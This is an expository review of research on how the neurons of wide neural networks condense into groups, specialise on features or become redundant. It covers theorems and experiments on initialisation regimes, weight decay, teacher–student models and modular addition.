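Small convolutional networks can condense in the same way. Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained a network with one convolutional layer of 32 channels on MNIST, starting from extremely small weights. They compared the channels by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. When the network reached 100% training accuracy, most channels pointed close to one of two opposite directions. This similarity was clearer in the channels' outputs than in their weights. The network classified 97.62% of new digits correctly despite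 having very few distinct channels.

The most realistic example is a trained ResNet-18 that classifies ImageNet photographs with 73.16% accuracy. The researchers compared its channels with one another, both by their weights and by their outputs on 512 images. Both comparisons showed much more condensation in the last convolutional layer than in the first. The results are heat maps of cosine similarity, so they do not give the number of groups or show how many channels could be merged without reducing accuracy. They also cover only one width, so they do not show whether a wider last layer would have more groups or larger ones.

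### Does ordinary initialisation lead to condensation?

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, worked out how small the starting weights must be. Their network has one hidden layer, and its output is again the sum of the neurons' contributions multiplied by a scale factor s. The output weights start at a typical size β₁ and the input weights at a typical size β₂. As the layer grows, two exponents, γ and γ′, describe how these quantities change:

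s × β₁ × β₂ ∝ N^(−γ) and β₁/β₂ ∝ N^(−γ′).

A larger γ means that each neuron contributes less at the start. A positive γ′ means that the output weights start out smaller than the input weights, by a factor that grows with the width. To measure how far the neurons move, Luo and colleagues divided the change in the list of all input weights by the length of that list at the start:

RD = |W(t) − W(0)| / |W(0)|.

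They proved two theorems about the largest value that RD reaches during training, as N goes to infinity:

- If γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, it approaches zero.
- If γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, it grows without limit.

The first theorem describes the kernel regime. The second describes the condensed regime (the paper's term) and also assumes that training reaches a low error. At the boundary between the two regimes, the neurons move by an amount comparable to their starting size.

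A rough calculation explains the boundary. If all N neurons contribute in the same direction, their starting weights can produce an output of about N × N^(−γ) = N^(1−γ), whereas the labels have a size of about 1. When γ is below 1, this possible output is much larger than the labels in a very wide layer, so tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. With γ = 2 and 10,000 neurons, the starting weights can produce only about 0.0001, so some weights must grow by a large factor. If the output weights start far smaller than the input weights, all the growth can happen in the output weights while the input weights barely change. The condition γ′ > γ − 1 covers that case.

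Both theorems concern only how far the weights move, so neither proves that the neurons gather into groups. The evidence for condensation comes from experiments that trained networks with 1,000, 10,000 and a million neurons on four data points. In the condensed regime, the groups became tighter as the layer grew wider. On the boundary, condensation hardly changed with width. Experiments on MNIST with up to 250,000 neurons gave similar results.

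The table shows where common ways of setting the starting weights fall. The LeCun and He schemes set a neuron's starting weights according to its number of inputs, while the Xavier scheme also uses its number of outputs. The last row is the rule from the 100-neuron experiment, extended to any width.

| Starting weights | γ | γ′ | Regime at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, He | ½ | ½ | Kernel |
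| 1/√N scaling | ½ | 0 | Kernel |
| Xavier | 1 | 0 | Boundary |
| 1/N scaling | 1 | 0 | Boundary |
| 100-neuron experiment | 4 | 0 | Condensed |

None of the ordinary schemes meets the conditions for the condensed regime, but the last layer of ResNet-18 still condensed. This does not contradict the theorems, which cover only infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with nothing added to the loss. Practical training usually includes other elements, at least two of which can also cause condensation.

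Dropout switches off a random set of neurons at each training step. Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe experiments in which layers of 1,000 tanh neurons condensed under dropout even though their starting weights were not small. A plausible reason is that the remaining neurons have to make up for the missing ones, which is easier if several neurons do the same job.

The other is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers routinely add to the loss. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 ReLU neurons on four data points, with starting weights large enough for the kernel regime. The target was a sum of two ReLUs. The data error reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the neurons still pointed in scattered directions. The neurons then shrank until about epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000, the active neurons formed two tight groups, and the network's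 output closely matched the target.

Weight decay shrinks all of a neuron's weights in proportion, so it does not turn the neuron directly. But it keeps the network's output slightly away from the labels, so the residuals never vanish. As the neurons shrink, the residuals grow and turn the neurons more strongly towards a few directions. Part of the proof assumes conditions that the researchers observed in their experiments, such as nearly stable neuron sizes. With other targets, the neurons formed more groups than the target had directions, so condensation does not guarantee one group for each true feature.

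### What the best regularised networks look like

Weight decay also changes which wide networks are best, whether or not training finds them. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weight doesn't change the output. The weight decay penalty is lowest when the input and output weights have equal size, and it is then proportional to |v| × |w|, the neuron's strength. The penalty for the whole network is then proportional to the sum of its neurons' strengths.

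de Dios and Bruna (2020), in *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that every solution with the lowest total cost has only a finite number of distinct neurons, even if the layer is infinitely wide. Their proof combines neurons that respond to the same training examples. Take two neurons that have output weight 1, are active on exactly the same examples, and have input weights (3, 0) and (0, 4). On each of those examples, both simply output their weighted sums, so one neuron with input weights (3, 4) gives the same total. The two original neurons have a combined strength of 3 + 4 = 7, whereas the replacement has a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A solution that kept both neurons would not be the cheapest.

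These two neurons were not copies, and merging them can change the output on new examples, so the penalty removes more than duplicates. The number of distinct neurons left is finite but may still be large. Its bound depends on how many different sets of training examples a neuron can be active on. That count grows roughly as nᵈ for n examples with d inputs, so it is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples with ten inputs. At least one optimal solution needs no more than n distinct neurons, but others may use more.

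*A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (Del Grande, Brune and Carioni, 2026) also proves that every optimal solution is sparse. It gives conditions under which the number of distinct neurons stays the same when the labels contain a little noise and the penalty is small.

Training can favour few distinct neurons even without any penalty. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) studied classifiers trained until they separate two classes. They proved that if training an infinitely wide network converges, the resulting network maximises the margin (its lowest confidence on any training example) for a given total strength of the neurons. Maximising the margin in this way favours sparse solutions, which have few distinct neurons. The theorem does not prove that training converges, and its main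 version does not cover ordinary ReLU.

In their experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons, the boundary between the classes was made of straight pieces when they trained both layers, and was a smooth curve when they trained only the output layer. One network with very large starting weights first approached the kernel solution and later moved to the sparse one. Like the weight-decay experiment, this suggests that a network can behave as it would in the kernel regime for part of training and then stop doing so.

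Random noise can make the distribution of neurons sparse or spread out, depending on where it is added. De Dios and Bruna showed that adding noise to the labels during training also leads to a penalty with sparse solutions. Adding noise to the weights instead favours spread-out distributions, and the best distribution is then a smooth density. This is the continuum case, in which the layer contains no exact copies, however wide it is.

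A theorem that guarantees few distinct neurons doesn't determine how many copies of each there are. Weight decay penalises one neuron with strength 1 as much as 1,000 copies with strength 0.001 each. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies a penalty that can favour the single neuron by raising each neuron's strength to a power p below 1. With p = ½, the penalty is still 1 for the single neuron but about 32 for the 1,000 copies together. The best solutions then have no more active neurons than there are training examples, so in a much wider layer almost all the neurons are inactive.

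Without such a penalty, the activation function can affect whether neurons become copies. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) examines the early training of networks that start with small weights. With ReLU, many neurons in each layer stayed active, but they were usually copies, and one neuron per layer could have produced the same output. With activation functions that grow faster than linearly, such as the square of ReLU, usually only a few neurons kept weights clearly different from zero, and the rest became nearly idle.

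## When neurons compete for a feature, does one win or do all share it?

Ordinary weight decay does not favour a single car detector over many weaker copies, so the outcome depends on the course of training. Neurons learning the same feature are all trained on the same error, and when one reduces it, less is left to train the others. A neuron that changes quickly can therefore take over a feature before the others have changed much.

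Researchers study this question in the teacher–student setup, where the teacher network has one hidden layer of M neurons and the student has one of N. The inputs are independent random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution. The student usually sees a new example at every step, so it cannot memorise a training set. A student neuron has specialised when its input weights point in the same direction as those of one teacher neuron. Researchers can measure this match directly because they know the teacher's weights.

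### The plateau on which all neurons are alike

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla (1995) followed these matches through training. Their neurons had an S-shaped activation function, and every output weight stayed at 1. When three student neurons learned from three teacher neurons, the error fell quickly, stayed nearly constant for a long time, and then dropped towards zero.

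On the plateau, the three student neurons are almost the same. With small steps, each points towards the average of the three teacher directions. The teacher directions are perpendicular to one another, so each student neuron is about 55 degrees away from every teacher neuron. This average direction captures what the teacher neurons have in common. If the student neurons were exactly alike, they could never separate.

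Random starting weights prevent the student neurons from staying equally matched to every teacher neuron. If one student neuron starts slightly closer to teacher neuron A than to B or C, its match with A grows, and its matches with B and C each shrink by half as much. The difference grows exponentially, so even a starting difference of 10⁻¹² eventually becomes large, and each student neuron ends up matching a different teacher neuron. The plateau before this separation is longer if the neurons start out more alike, and halving the step size roughly doubles its length.

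### What happens to the spare neurons?

With three neurons on each side, every student neuron has a teacher neuron to match. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, gave the student more neurons than the teacher and added a little random noise to the labels. The result depended on the activation function and on which weights they trained:

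| Activation function | Weights trained | What the student neurons did | Final error as the student grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | Input weights only | One matched each teacher neuron, the rest were idle | Rose |
| S-shaped | Both layers | Formed groups of near-copies | Fell |
| ReLU | Input weights only | All overlapped with some teacher neuron | Rose |
| ReLU | Both layers | Probably shared the work | Stayed the same |

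When the output weights stay at 1, arithmetic explains much of the difference between the activation functions. Two ReLU neurons with input weights half as long as the teacher's add up to exactly one teacher neuron's output, so they can share the feature. An S-shaped neuron levels off at 1, but two copies add up to 2, so the student fits better if one neuron matches the teacher neuron and the other contributes nothing.

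The idle neurons still did some harm, because they kept responding to the noise in the labels. For S-shaped neurons and small steps, the final error is about

(σ²η/2π) × (N − M + M/√3),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With two teacher neurons, a student with five neurons therefore ends up with 3.6 times the error of a student with two.

Once the output weights could change too, S-shaped neurons could share a feature by dividing its output weight between them. In one run with five student neurons and two teacher neurons, two students matched one teacher neuron and three matched the other. Within each group, the output weights added up to roughly the teacher's value. The copies averaged out some of the noise, and with a single teacher neuron the final error fell in proportion to 1/N. With fixed output weights, the same algorithm had produced idle neurons instead of copies when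 learning from the same kind of teacher.

Some large students did not reach this even division. They stayed for a long time on a plateau with too many neurons matching one teacher neuron and too few matching another. The error there was only slightly higher than with an even division, so the gradient that could have corrected the imbalance was weak.

### A race between two neurons

The contrast between S-shaped and ReLU neurons depends on how training starts. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed both outcomes by choosing starting weights that made the ReLU student specialise and the S-shaped student's neurons share the work. With one teacher neuron and two student neurons, how unequal the two output weights were at the start had the strongest influence for both activation functions, although the overall size of the weights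 also mattered.

To explain this, they analysed a linear network with two hidden neurons, each forming a separate pathway from input to output. The key quantity is a neuron's weight imbalance,

δ = v² − |w|²,

where v is its output weight and |w| is the length of its input weights. If g is the training signal that reaches the neuron, a small step changes v by η × (w·g) and w by η × v × g. Both v² and |w|² then change by about 2η × v × (w·g), so their difference stays the same. With infinitely small steps, a neuron keeps its starting imbalance throughout training. This is also true of ReLU neurons.

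The imbalance sets the neuron's speed. Let ω = v|w| be a pathway's strength, and suppose that its input weights already point in the right direction and that the two strengths should add up to 1. Then

dω/dt = √(δ² + 4ω²) × (1 − ω₁ − ω₂).

The last factor is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways. The square root is larger for the pathway with the larger imbalance.

Jarvis and colleagues define a pathway's escape time as the moment when its strength first becomes noticeable, and its hitting time as the moment when it has almost reached its final value. The network specialises if the fast pathway reaches its hitting time before the slow one reaches its escape time, because by then almost no error remains for the slow pathway to learn from. The slow pathway's escape time keeps moving later as the fast pathway removes the error.

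Suppose the imbalances are 1 and 0.01, and both strengths start near zero. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the strengths keep the imbalances' ratio of 100 to 1. The fast pathway therefore ends at about 0.99 and the slow one at about 0.01, although the slow pathway would eventually have reached 1 on its own. If both imbalances were 0.01, each pathway would end at 0.5. In this model, the split therefore depends on the ratio between the imbalances, and speeding up the slow pathway restores sharing.

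Jarvis and colleagues also tried unequal starting weights in a β-VAE, a network that compresses a picture, here of simple three-dimensional shapes, into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from it. Ideally, each number tracks one property, such as an object's colour. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers and larger ones in the last encoder layer improved a standard score for how well the numbers separate these properties, while the reconstructions stayed about equally good. This is a first sign that the effect extends beyond artificial labels, but the score measures a short list of numbers, not the neurons of a very wide layer.

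### Eight identical neurons, one winner

In the linear model, the slow pathway starts with almost no strength and stays weak. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that neurons can also lose a feature that they initially share equally. Its example has one teacher neuron of strength 1 and eight ReLU student neurons. All eight start with the same direction and the same coefficient, q = v|w| = 1/8.

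These two quantities determine everything a neuron contributes to the output. They do not determine its imbalance, since v can grow while w shrinks in proportion (the "hidden gauge" of the title). A student with δ = +32 and one with δ = −32 compute the same thing at the start, but they learn very differently:

| Imbalance δ | Output weight v | Input length \|w\| | Coefficient q | Speed factor for q | Speed factor for direction |
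|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32 | 5.66 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 32 | 256 |
| −32 | 0.022 | 5.66 | 0.125 | 32 | 0.004 |

The speed factors come from the equations of training. Let u be the neuron's direction, a list of numbers of length 1, and let r again be the residual, the label minus the network's output. Then

dq/dt = (v² + |w|²) × (average of r × max(0, u·x)),

du/dt = (v/|w|) × (the part of g perpendicular to u),

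where g is the average of r × x, counting only inputs that activate the neuron. The first speed factor equals √(δ² + 4q²), so it does not depend on the sign of δ. The second does. A large output weight strengthens the gradient on the input weights, and a short list of input weights turns further for a change of the same size. At the start, the favoured student can therefore turn about 65,000 times as fast as the others.

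If all eight imbalances are equal, the students stay identical as they turn towards the teacher, and each finishes with a coefficient of 1/8. If one student has an imbalance of +32 and the other seven have −32, the student with +32 turns to the teacher's direction and its coefficient rises to 1. The other seven hardly turn, and their coefficients shrink to zero.

The favoured student removes the error before the other seven can turn far enough to share the feature, because directions change more slowly than coefficients. Once the favoured student matches the teacher, anything the others add in the wrong direction makes the output worse, so training reduces their coefficients. The signal that could still have turned them disappears along with the error.

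Both networks end up computing the same function, so only an internal test, such as removing neurons, can tell them apart. Looking at activity alone would be misleading, because the seven losing neurons keep input weights of length 5.66 and still respond strongly to inputs. Their output weights are practically zero, so they have almost no effect on the output, and they are redundant with one another because they all respond in the same way.

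### How general is the eight-neuron result?

Wang first measures the effect of the imbalance on a single student. If θ is its angle to a teacher neuron of strength 1, the two equations become

dq/dt = −(v² + |w|²) × (q/2 − κ), with κ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π,

dθ/dt = −(v/|w|) × sin θ × (π − θ)/2π.

A student with a large negative imbalance and an angle of 60 degrees first settles at a coefficient of about 0.61, the best value for that direction, and then turns slowly towards the teacher. For a large imbalance of size D, the time to reach a given accuracy is proportional to D if the imbalance is negative and to 1/D if it is positive. The ratio of the first time to the second therefore grows as D², so doubling D makes the ratio about four times as large.

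The main theorem covers any number of students from two upwards, under these assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and each training step uses the average over all possible inputs.
- The teacher is a single ReLU neuron.
- The students start as duplicates with coefficient 1/N, at most 60 degrees from the teacher's direction.
- One student has imbalance +D, all the others have −D, and D is large enough for the number of students.

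The favoured student then converges to the teacher, and every other coefficient goes to zero. After an initial period no longer than a constant times 1/D, the error falls exponentially, and each losing direction can still turn by a total distance at most of order 1/D². Wang proves the same outcome for ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps.

The proof is harder to apply to very wide layers. The D it requires grows faster than N^(3/4), so going from eight students to 8,000 raises it more than 170-fold. Another theorem allows the students to start slightly different, but the permitted difference shrinks faster than 1/N^(3/2). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller imbalance might still produce a single winner.

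Standard starting weights do not favour one neuron in this way. Under the He scheme, the squared length of a neuron's input weights is about 2 and its squared output weight is about 2/N. In a wide layer, almost every neuron therefore has an imbalance close to −2, and the neurons differ mainly in direction. Weight decay also shrinks imbalances exponentially, although a strongly favoured neuron may win the feature before its imbalance fades.

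Wang's experiments with two teacher neurons and eight students show how direction and imbalance interact. The students started in different directions, and two of them had positive imbalances. When one of these two started near each teacher neuron, they learned the features in all 20 runs at every imbalance tested. Giving the positive imbalances to a different pair, again with one student near each teacher, changed which neurons learned the features. But when both students with positive imbalances started closer to the same teacher neuron, other students sometimes kept part of the second feature.

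### How much data does specialisation need?

One neuron wins a feature only if training reaches the point where neurons specialise. In larger networks this can take a great deal of data, even when the student has no spare neurons.

*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) studies students that train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. In its theory, which describes layers with many neurons but far more inputs, specialisation requires a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. In simulations with ten neurons and 500 inputs (5,000 trainable weights), gradient descent reached the specialised solution only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU (roughly 11,500 examples) and 2.5 for an S-shaped function (roughly 12,500).

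With fewer examples and weak weight decay, the student memorised instead. In this phase, students trained on the same examples from different starting weights develop neurons that resemble one another but match none of the teacher's. Finding the same neuron in several trained networks therefore does not prove that it represents a true feature of the task.

*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) considers wider layers, in which the number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The teacher and student are equally wide, and each training step uses a new example. The student first learns the part of the teacher's function that is linear in the inputs and then, for activation functions such as ReLU, the quadratic part. At this point its error has fallen, but no student neuron matches any particular teacher neuron. The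 correct information is mixed across the whole layer, much like a distributed code.

Specialisation comes later, because it depends on the finer parts of the function. Let r now be the degree of the first term beyond the quadratic one when the activation function is written as a series of polynomials (Hermite polynomials). It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. A student neuron's match with a teacher neuron grows at a rate proportional to the match raised to the power r − 1. The best match at the start is only about √(log N/N), so growth is extremely slow at first. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows as

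N^r / (log N)^(r−2).

Doubling both the width and the number of inputs quadruples the number of weights, but it multiplies the number of examples needed by 8 for tanh and 16 for ReLU, ignoring the logarithm.

This estimate assumes that the step size shrinks as the network grows, so that random variation between examples does not obscure the small matches. In simulations with a fixed step size and up to 560 neurons, specialisation came sooner, and the number of examples needed grew roughly as N^(1+r/2), or N³ for ReLU. This is probably because the network learns the linear and quadratic parts first, which constrains the weights and suppresses much of the noise. Zhou and colleagues call this quadratic shielding. By their estimate, it lets ReLU networks specialise about 75 times sooner, but it does not change the power of N.

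### Do spare neurons help?

Extra neurons do little to shorten the early plateau, at least in one solvable case. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, analysed neurons that output the square of their weighted sum. During the plateau, each student neuron aligns with the teacher independently, so a larger student gains little more than extra chances that a neuron starts well aligned. With three teacher neurons and initial matches of about 0.01, their formula implies that a student with 300 neurons reduces the error by a tenth in only 8% less time than a student with three, even with a proportionally larger step size.

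Spare neurons can help much more at the end of training, when a ReLU student may get stuck. Some of its neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match, and the others adjust to compensate, so the gradient vanishes even though errors remain. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, ran 10,000 simulations for each of three student sizes, with 17 teacher neurons and all output weights fixed at 1. Students with 17 neurons reached zero error in 13% of runs, those with 18 in 59%, and those with 19 in 99.6%. In a separate comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent succeeded in 13%, 64% and 78% of runs, so the benefit of the second spare neuron is less certain than that of the first. When the output weights were also trained, 99.5% of the students with 19 neurons succeeded.

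So a student can need more neurons to find all the features than to represent them afterwards. Inspecting the trained network would not reveal that the extra neurons had helped during training.

The squared neurons of Bocchi and colleagues also show that a feature need not have an identifiable owner. If two teacher neurons compute the weighted sums a and b, the output depends on a² + b². But

a² + b² = ((a + b)/√2)² + ((a − b)/√2)²,

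so two student neurons that each mix both features produce exactly the same output as two specialised ones. Infinitely many such mixtures have zero error. With small steps, training converges to the one closest to the starting weights, and since those are random, it will almost never be the specialised one. Neither more data nor longer training would change that.

### What carries over to image networks?

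The predictions about which neuron wins and how long it takes depend on Gaussian inputs, but the conserved imbalance and the shared error do not. When Goldt and colleagues used MNIST digits as inputs, the error of students with fixed output weights still rose with the number of spare neurons. This was only a partial test, because the labels still came from a teacher network. In photographs, wheels and windows tend to appear together, which can guide neurons towards detecting cars in a way that independent random numbers cannot. Clustered data has some of this structure, so specialisation on it needs separate treatment.

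The data thresholds do not apply directly to InceptionV1. It has several million weights and was trained on little more than a million photographs, far fewer than 2.3 per weight, yet it has a car detector. Photographs per weight is probably the wrong measure, because a convolutional neuron processes many patches of each photograph and the patches are far from random.

A known teacher also fixes the number of features in advance, so it is clear which student neurons are spare. Nobody has a comparable list of features for ImageNet. If the number of features grows with the network's width, neurons may compete less for each feature than in these models, or not at all.

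Wang's rescaling offers a way to test whether neurons in an image network race to learn a feature. Before training, one could multiply the outgoing weights of selected ReLU channels by some number and divide their incoming weights and constants by the same number, so that the network still computes the same function at the start. If the car detector then tended to form in those channels, that would be direct evidence that the speed of learning determines which neurons specialise.

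## Can neurons be specialised and redundant at the same time?

In the teacher–student models, every teacher neuron could affect the label of every input. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks on data in which the useful feature differs from one group of inputs to the next. For example, wheels and windows help to identify a car, but not to tell one breed of dog from another. The networks developed specialised neurons, on average several for each group. Whether these neurons are also redundant depends on how alike they are.

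### An experiment with 25 clusters

Each input was a list of 60 numbers and came from one of 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 numbers identified the cluster. In cluster 7, for example, the seventh number was close to 1 and the other 24 were close to 0. The next 25 numbers varied at random, and only one of them affected the label in each cluster. In cluster 7, the label was a curved function of the 32nd number, such as its sine. In cluster 8, it depended on the 33rd number instead. The last ten numbers never affected the label. The network had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and was trained on 500,000 examples that were not labelled by cluster.

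Let μ be the direction that identifies a cluster and p its predictive direction, the one that determines the label. For cluster 7, these are the axes of the seventh and 32nd numbers. A neuron with input weights w has the specialisation score

S = the largest value, over all clusters, of √((w·μ)² + (w·p)²) / |w|.

The score S is 1 if all the neuron's weight lies on the two directions of a single cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if S was at least 0.9. When they gave the neurons random directions instead, almost none reached that threshold.

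A second score measures what the neuron responds to:

M = (mean squared activity on the neuron's own cluster) / (sum of the mean squared activities on all clusters).

A neuron that responds equally to all 25 clusters has M = 0.04. If M is above 0.5, more than half of the neuron's response comes from its own cluster.

A neuron can be specialised, as measured by S, without being monosemantic, as measured by M. If all its weight is on the 32nd number, S is 1 but M is only 0.04, because that number varies the same way in every cluster. To respond only to cluster 7, the neuron also has to use the seventh number. With weights of 3 on the seventh number and 1 on the 32nd, and a constant of −3, it is active for half the inputs from cluster 7 and about 0.25% of inputs from other clusters.

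The researchers compared ReLU with three other activation functions. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons compute two weighted sums, pass one through an activation function and multiply the results, so one sum can switch the other on or off. In the table, a neuron is active if it belongs to the smallest set of neurons that makes up 99.9% of the layer's total strength. The last column is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the paper.

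| Activation function | Active neurons (of 4,096) | Specialised, as a share of active | M above 0.5, as a share of specialised | Neurons per cluster that pass both tests (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 16 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 6 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 7 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 4 |

For ReLU, 15.7% of 3,879 neurons is about 609, and 65.7% of those is about 400, or an average of 16 for each of the 25 clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues do not give counts for individual clusters.

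At the same width and on the same data, the activation function made a large difference to how many neurons were active and how many were specialised. The ReLU layer kept 95% of its neurons active, but most were not specialised. In the GELU layer, almost nine in ten neurons were close to idle, and most of the rest were specialised. Both layers still had several neurons per cluster. For a second experiment, which had 50 clusters with overlapping directions, the same calculation gives about 15 ReLU neurons and five GELU neurons per cluster.

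### Why a wider layer gains coverage and duplicates together

Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved a theorem about how neurons come to specialise. It covers a simplified case with K clusters, where the label is a cubic function of the predictive number. The ReLU network starts with tiny input weights and zero output weights, and each training step uses the average over all possible inputs. Early in training, every neuron turns towards the plane formed by the two directions of one cluster. Smaller starting weights let it get closer to that plane.

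As in the early stage of condensation, the neurons do not yet affect one another. Each neuron turns in the direction that makes its activity correlate more strongly with the label, either positively or negatively. If b and ρ are the parts of the neuron's direction along a cluster's μ and p, the size of that correlation is proportional to the size of

the sum, over all clusters, of b × e^(−b²/2) × ρ³.

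Because of the cube, a neuron has a higher correlation when it concentrates on one cluster. If a neuron in the best direction for one cluster were instead split equally between two, its correlation would fall to about 53% of its previous value. Mixed directions are also unstable, so a small lead for one cluster grows until the neuron loses its connection to the others.

Which cluster this is depends only on the neuron's random starting direction. The clusters are interchangeable, so each neuron has a chance of 1/K of specialising in any given cluster, independently of the other neurons. The chance that none of N neurons specialises in a given cluster is therefore

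(1 − 1/K)^N.

With 25 clusters, this gives:

| Neurons | Average number per cluster | Chance that a given cluster has none | Average number of clusters with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 36% | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.007 |

Twenty-five neurons could cover all 25 clusters if each took a different one, but the chance of that is about one in six billion. The paper's bound requires 196 neurons, or about eight per cluster, for a 99% chance of covering every cluster. In this model, adding neurons increases both coverage and duplication, because nothing directs a neuron towards a cluster that the others have missed.

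For 4,096 neurons, the theorem implies an average of 164 specialised neurons per cluster. The trained ReLU layer had only about 24, including those that also responded strongly to other clusters. One likely reason is that the theorem covers only early training, before neurons with a favourable weight imbalance can take over a feature from the others. The experiment also used a finite set of examples, several kinds of label function and Adam, a common variant of SGD. The theorem therefore explains why several neurons specialise in the same cluster, but not how many remain specialised at the end of training.

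### Are neurons for the same cluster copies?

In the theorem's simplified setting, many neurons are both specialised and redundant. The proof shows that a neuron can settle in only four directions for each cluster: 0.89p + 0.46μ, 0.89p − 0.46μ, and their opposites. By symmetry, all four are equally likely, so with 25 clusters, a layer of 4,096 neurons would have about 41 near each direction. Neurons in this model have no constant terms, so those that point in the same direction are copies up to scale. In practice they are near-copies, because the starting weights are small but not zero.

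Neurons that point in different directions are not copies of each other, even if they belong to the same cluster. Two neurons that point in opposite directions are never active for the same input, so neither can replace the other.

Four directions are also too few for the task. A ReLU neuron's output has a single bend, so a network needs several neurons with bends in different places to approximate a curve such as a sine. If z is a cluster's predictive number, two neurons might compute max(0, z) and max(0, z − 1) for inputs from that cluster. At z = 0.5, they output 0.5 and 0, and at z = 2, they output 2 and 1. The neurons share a feature, but neither is a scaled version of the other, and the network may need both.

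The specialisation score cannot distinguish such neurons from copies, because it ignores their constants. Two neurons can even have a perfect score for the same cluster with perpendicular weights, one along μ and the other along p. The 16 ReLU neurons per cluster might therefore be 16 copies, 16 different pieces of a curve, or something in between.

A removal test in the paper provides some indirect evidence. The researchers deleted every neuron outside the active set and then retrained only the output weights and the output constant:

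| Activation function | Neurons deleted | Test error before | After deletion | After retraining the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 217 | 0.0544 | 0.0851 | 0.0537 |
| GELU | 3,665 | 0.0235 | 0.0297 | 0.0240 |

In the GELU network, retraining the output almost restored the original accuracy, even though the deleted neurons made up 89% of the layer. In the ReLU network, deleting 5% of the layer raised the error by more than half, but the remaining neurons could fully make up for the loss. This may be because the strength measure also ignores constants. A neuron with tiny input weights can still add a constant amount to the output, and a new output constant can replace that amount.

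This test concerns the neurons outside the active set. As Abedsoltan and colleagues point out, it does not show that every neuron they kept was necessary. The paper does not include a more direct test, which would be to delete most of the specialised neurons for one cluster, retrain the output weights and measure the error on that cluster.

### Neurons that share a frequency but differ in phase

Networks trained on modular addition show more clearly how neurons can share a feature without being copies. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so on a 23-hour clock, 20 + 5 = 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a layer of 512 ReLU neurons on this task, using all 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22.

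After training, each neuron's input weight for the number x was proportional to cos(ωx + φ), where ω = 2πk/23. The frequency k is the number of times this wave repeats around the clock, and the phase φ determines where it starts. The layer used all 11 possible frequencies, with an average of about 47 neurons for each. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases were spread almost evenly around the circle.

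The output weights followed a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase. To see what this achieves, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with a square, which is easier to analyse. For the inputs x and y, one neuron's contribution to the score for answer j is then proportional to

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

The first term in the square brackets is the signal, which is largest when j is the correct sum. The other two terms are errors, and only they depend on the phase. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° cancel these errors exactly, because both the doubled and the quadrupled phases are evenly spaced around the circle. Deleting one of the three reduces the signal by a third and brings back errors as large as a single neuron's. Three neurons with the same phase would triple the errors along with the signal.

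In this task, neurons with varied phases are more useful than near-copies. He and colleagues tested this by constructing networks of 128 neurons with fixed strengths. With phases spread around the whole circle, the loss was 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵. With phases confined to 72°, it was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from assigning equal probability to all 23 answers.

Most of the neurons in a large group are still redundant. With squared activations, the activity of every neuron with the same frequency is a weighted sum of the same three functions of the input. Any three of these neurons with suitably different phases can therefore reproduce all the others. In a group of 47, 44 neurons are redundant, although no two need be copies. Deleting those 44 could still spoil the cancellation unless the output weights were adjusted. The count of three is not exact for ReLU neurons, but the trained network still computed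 every sum correctly when He and colleagues replaced its ReLUs with squares.

With ReLU, extra neurons can make the computation more precise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers, the kind of network used for language models, that had 512 ReLU neurons and learned to add on a 59-hour clock. If a frequency had a neuron for every possible phase, their contributions would add up to an integral over the whole circle:

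∫ max(0, cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)) × cos(ωj + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(x + y − j)).

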